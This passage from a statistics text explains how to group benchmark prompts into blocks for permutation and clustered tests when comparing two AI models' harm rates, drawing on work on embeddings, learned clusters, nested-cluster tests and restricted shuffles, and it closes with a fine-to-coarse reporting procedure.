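Embeddings offer a looser grouping. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used embeddings to compare the coverage of five safety benchmarks. They reduced each prompt's embedding to two dimensions and applied k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres.

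They used six clusters, with subjects such as self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. One standard method suggested five clusters and another suggested six, and they chose six partly because an existing list of harms led them to expect more categories. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, was about 0.47 out of a maximum of 1.

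The topic clusters are a useful map of topics, as intended, but they would make poor blocks. The design called for 8,175 prompts, so an average cluster would hold about 1,400 prompts from several benchmarks and many authors. Prompts by one author on two subjects would fall into different clusters. The clusters also ignore signs of where a prompt came from, such as its length. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and more than 700 in the other two.

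Under the sampling rule, a shared topic also doesn't justify putting prompts in one block if the benchmark covers every type of harm in the claim. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the prompts were sampled in clusters.

Even an accurate grouping by wording or meaning can miss shared causes of failure. A request for a weapon recipe and a request for a defamatory article share little text, but if both are framed as scenes in a novel, both may succeed if the model's safety training included few fictional requests. In agent benchmarks, two unrelated tasks may depend on the same faulty simulated tool. The multilingual maths problems discussed earlier had correlated scores despite sharing almost no words. An analyst should therefore consider what could make many items fail together, and record each item's format, language, tools and judge as well as its text.

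### Using the scores to choose the blocks

Wording is an imperfect guide to the blocks, but grouping items by their scores instead can produce a significant result from data with little evidence of a difference. Suppose the items are independent and models A and B disagree on 22 of them, with only A's response harmful on 14 and only B's on 8. The item-level test gives p = 0.29. If the 22 items are then grouped into six blocks so that A has exactly one more harmful response than B in each, for instance 3 to 2 in two blocks and 2 to 1 in the other four, the block sign-flip test gives p = 2/64 = 0.031.

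Few analysts would deliberately let the blocks depend on the signs, but a procedure that tries to make blocks resemble each other in their scores could do so by accident. The proof of exactness treats the blocks as fixed while the signs vary. If flipping the signs would have changed the blocks, the p-value is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

Choosing among several reasonable blockings by their results is a milder version of the same mistake. If an analyst runs three valid 5% tests and reports the smallest p-value, the false-positive rate can be as high as 15%. Reporting the largest p-value keeps the rate at or below 5% if at least one of the blockings is valid, because the largest p-value can't be below 5% unless the one from the valid blocking is too.

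Scores from other models on the same items are a better source, because they can show which templates tend to fail together without using the comparison being tested. The other models shouldn't be closely related to A or B, since two versions of one model may give nearly the same answers.

A recent method in spatial statistics uses the same data at every stage. Senanayake and Jeganathan (2025), in *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns*, look for distant regions with similar properties, such as patches of a tumour with the same mix of proteins. The method has four steps:

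1. Divide the map into connected clusters of locations with similar measurements.
2. Within each cluster, group the locations into blocks by applying k-means to the same measurements.
3. For each pair of clusters, measure the difference between their distributions, and compare it with the differences after randomly exchanging whole blocks between the two.
4. Give clusters the same label if the test finds no difference between them.

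In simulations of eight settings with 100 runs each, the median false-positive and false-negative rates were both zero, and at most 4 runs in any setting contained an error. Six of the 21 pairs of clusters in each run had the same distribution, so with the correction used for multiple tests, an exact test should have produced a false positive in roughly 20 of the 100 runs in each setting.

The choice of blocks may explain this. K-means puts high values in one block and low values in another, so exchanging blocks creates larger differences than chance would between two similar regions, and the real difference looks small beside them. Reusing the data seems to make the test too cautious here. This leads to wrongly merged regions, because the fourth step treats a non-significant result as evidence of similarity. Little of this problem could show up in the simulations, because the means of the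 different regions were at least four standard deviations apart. In a test of two models' harm rates, where the gaps of interest are small, blocks chosen from the scores could cause errors in either direction.

### Learning clusters from distances

An algorithm can choose blocks safely if it works from something other than the outcomes. Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, developed such a method for data with a known distance between observations:

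1. For each number of clusters from 2 up to a small maximum, partition the observations using the distances alone. The algorithm is k-medoids, which resembles k-means but uses actual observations as the centres.
2. Fit a simple model of how correlation fades with distance, and simulate data from it.
3. In the simulated data, find the number of clusters and the p-value threshold that give the most power while keeping false positives at or below 5%. The threshold can be stricter than 5% but never looser.
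4. Test the real data with that choice, using either a t-test on one estimate per cluster or sign flips of those estimates.

The outcomes still affect the number of clusters through the second step. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the selection has a negligible effect on the test's result in large samples. This assumption holds if the analyst fixes the number of clusters in advance, or if the selected number settles on a single value as the data grow.

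They tested the method on simulated outcomes for 205 Afghan districts, observed in two election rounds. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test in a regression found an effect that didn't exist, both when the fitted model of correlation was right and when it was wrong.

| Method | Fitted model right | Fitted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| each district as a cluster | 57.7% | 63.9% |
| each district as a cluster, with a stricter threshold from the fitted model | 4.7% | 35.9% |
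| t-test on learned clusters | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| sign flips on learned clusters | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Adjusting the threshold worked only when the model was right, while using a few large clusters also worked when it was wrong. None of the partitions was strictly correct, because correlation in the simulations crossed every boundary. Cao and colleagues used a maximum of eight clusters and say that finding the "correct" number isn't the goal.

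Their real example measured the effect of insurgent attacks on voter turnout. Treating districts as independent gave an estimate of −0.145, with an interval from −0.265 to −0.025. The t-test with five learned clusters gave an interval from −1.32 to 1.08, and sign flips with six clusters gave one from −1.50 to 0.08. The apparent effect was no longer significant, and the intervals were too wide to show much about its size.

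Applying this method to distances between prompts would be risky. The theory requires observations to be spread fairly evenly, but templated prompts form dense clumps. It also requires most observations to lie well inside their clusters, but in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, a large share of points can be near a boundary. Most importantly, the correlation between scores has to fade with distance, but prompts worded very differently can fail for the same reason. The method is better suited to map tiles and driving scenes.

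### Testing whether coarser blocks are needed

An analyst with two nested groupings, such as templates within authors, can get some evidence from the scores about which grouping is needed. The score-variance test of MacKinnon and colleagues compares the clustered variance under the two groupings. The difference is made up of products of totals from different fine blocks (templates) within the same coarse block (author). If those totals are unrelated, the products should average about zero.

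Suppose four people wrote the eight templates in the 80-item example, two each in order. The net counts minus their average of 1.5 are 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. Leaving out small-sample corrections, the test works as follows:

1. Multiply the two values for each author: 15.75, −3.75, 3.75 and 6.25. They sum to 22, and counting each pair in both orders gives 44.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of that number as √(4 × the sum of the squared products), which is 35.5.
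3. Divide. The ratio is 1.24, for a one-sided p-value of 0.11.

There is only weak evidence that templates by the same author favour the same model. When there are this few blocks, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap version of the test rather than relying on the normal distribution.

With several nested levels, the procedure first tests independent items against the finest blocks, then moves up one level after each significant result. In large samples, it never stops at a level that is too fine, and it picks one that is too coarse about 5% of the time. In small samples, it can easily miss real dependence. In simulations with 12 coarse clusters, the test chose the level for each interval. When coarse clustering was moderate, these intervals covered the true value less often than intervals that always used the coarse level. The shortfall was much smaller with a 20% threshold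 for the preliminary test than with 5%, because the test then switched to coarse blocks more readily. In the eight-template example, the test would move from template blocks to author blocks at a 20% threshold but not at 5%.

The appropriate level can also differ between questions about the same data. In the Tennessee experiment, with an adjustment for average differences between schools, the test supported clustering by school for the effect of small classes (p = 0.004) but not for the effect of an aide (p = 0.34). Similarly, comparing models A and B on a benchmark could require author blocks, while comparing A and C could require only template blocks.

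A non-significant result is weak evidence for the finer level, especially with few coarse blocks. The test also can't determine whether the claim extends to new authors, because that depends on the target. MacKinnon and colleagues consider it safest to report results for more than one plausible level alongside the tests.

### Shuffling only among similar items

If items have no clear blocks, an analyst testing an attribute might let each item exchange scores only with similar ones. Some geneticists shuffle traits only among people of similar ancestry, and some ecologists only among nearby sites. This restriction can break the group condition from the proof of exactness, which requires that any two permitted shuffles in a row also make a permitted shuffle. If items 1 and 2 are similar enough to exchange scores, and so are 2 and 3, two permitted swaps can move a score from 1 to 3, which may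 be too dissimilar to exchange scores directly.

Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, show how badly this can fail. In their example, one central item is close enough to every other item to exchange scores with it, but no two of the others are close enough. With n items, the only permitted arrangements are the real one and the n − 1 swaps involving the central item. They choose a statistic whose sign reverses whenever two scores change places. Half the time it is positive in the real data and negative in every permitted swap, so p = 1/n. With 100 items, the test therefore gives p = 0.01 half the time when the null hypothesis is true. The statistic is contrived, so the example doesn't estimate the usual error, but it rules out any general guarantee.

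The correction replaces each shuffle with two. Each of the two may move a score at most half the permitted distance, so the combined move stays within the limit. Under the null hypothesis, the p-value then has at most a 2α chance of being α or less, so a threshold of 2.5% guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%.

The correction relies on the arrangement between the two shuffles, called the midpoint here. Half-distance shuffles are reversible, so the real data and each shuffled copy are both one random half-distance shuffle away from the midpoint. Given the midpoint, they are independent and have the same distribution, so comparing them is valid. The analyst doesn't observe the midpoint, so the p-value in effect averages over all possible midpoints, and an average of valid p-values can be too small by a factor of at most two. In the example with the central item, no other item is within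 half the distance, so every shuffle leaves the data unchanged and p is always 1.

Barber and Ramdas also derive a bound for balanced permutations, which move exactly half of each group to the other. The bound's main term is again 2α, and they expect its second term to shrink in proportion to the number of observations. The loss of control is therefore limited, except at very small p-values.

The corrected test doesn't solve the problem of unknown blocks, because its guarantee assumes independent items whose scores are unrelated to both the attribute and the feature that defines similarity. Scores that are correlated within hidden templates violate that assumption. An analyst who believes that any two similar items are exactly exchangeable has a simpler option. If swapping two similar items is always valid, any sequence of such swaps is valid too. The analyst can therefore treat each group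 of items connected by chains of similar pairs as a block, shuffle freely within it, and get an exact test. If chaining makes the groups implausibly large, the assumption about similar pairs was probably wrong.

### Reporting from fine to coarse

An analyst can't remove the uncertainty about blocks, but can stop it from influencing which result gets reported:

1. Before looking at either model's scores, list the candidate blockings and the reason for each. Fix the similarity thresholds, and save the assignment of items to blocks.
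2. Make the blockings nested where possible, by merging any blocks that a coarser grouping would cut across. If two groupings are crossed, use the two-way methods from the previous section.
3. Count the blocks at each level, and work out the smallest p-value that a sign flip could give.
4. Report the estimate, interval and p-value at every level, from single items to the coarsest grouping.
5. Base the claim on the coarsest credible blocking that leaves enough blocks. A blocking is credible if the items were plausibly sampled in those groups and the claim extends to new ones. Six blocks are the minimum for a sign flip at the 5% level, and a dozen or more are much better if harms are rare or concentrated.

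The table shows an example of such a report for 500 requests, where model A's harm rate is 5 points higher than model B's. The standard errors are made up, and the intervals use t multipliers.

| Blocks | Number | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Smallest possible sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single items | 500 | 1.2 | 2.6 to 7.4 | below 0.0001 |
| near-copies | 310 | 1.4 | 2.2 to 7.8 | below 0.0001 |
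| templates | 50 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 8.6 | below 0.0001 |
| source documents | 14 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 9.3 | 0.0001 |
| authors | 3 | 1.6 | −1.9 to 11.9 | 0.25 |

The standard error is smaller at the author level, which can easily happen by chance when there are only three blocks. It can also happen with more blocks. In the Tennessee data, without the adjustment for schools, the effect of an aide was significant with 75 school clusters (p = 0.031) but not with 330 classroom clusters. An analyst who chose the level after seeing those results could have reported either conclusion, so the rule for choosing the level has to be set before the results are known.

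In the made-up report, source documents are the coarsest level with enough blocks, so the analyst can claim that A is more harmful on requests that these three authors might write from new documents. The analyst would need requests written by more people to extend that claim to other authors.
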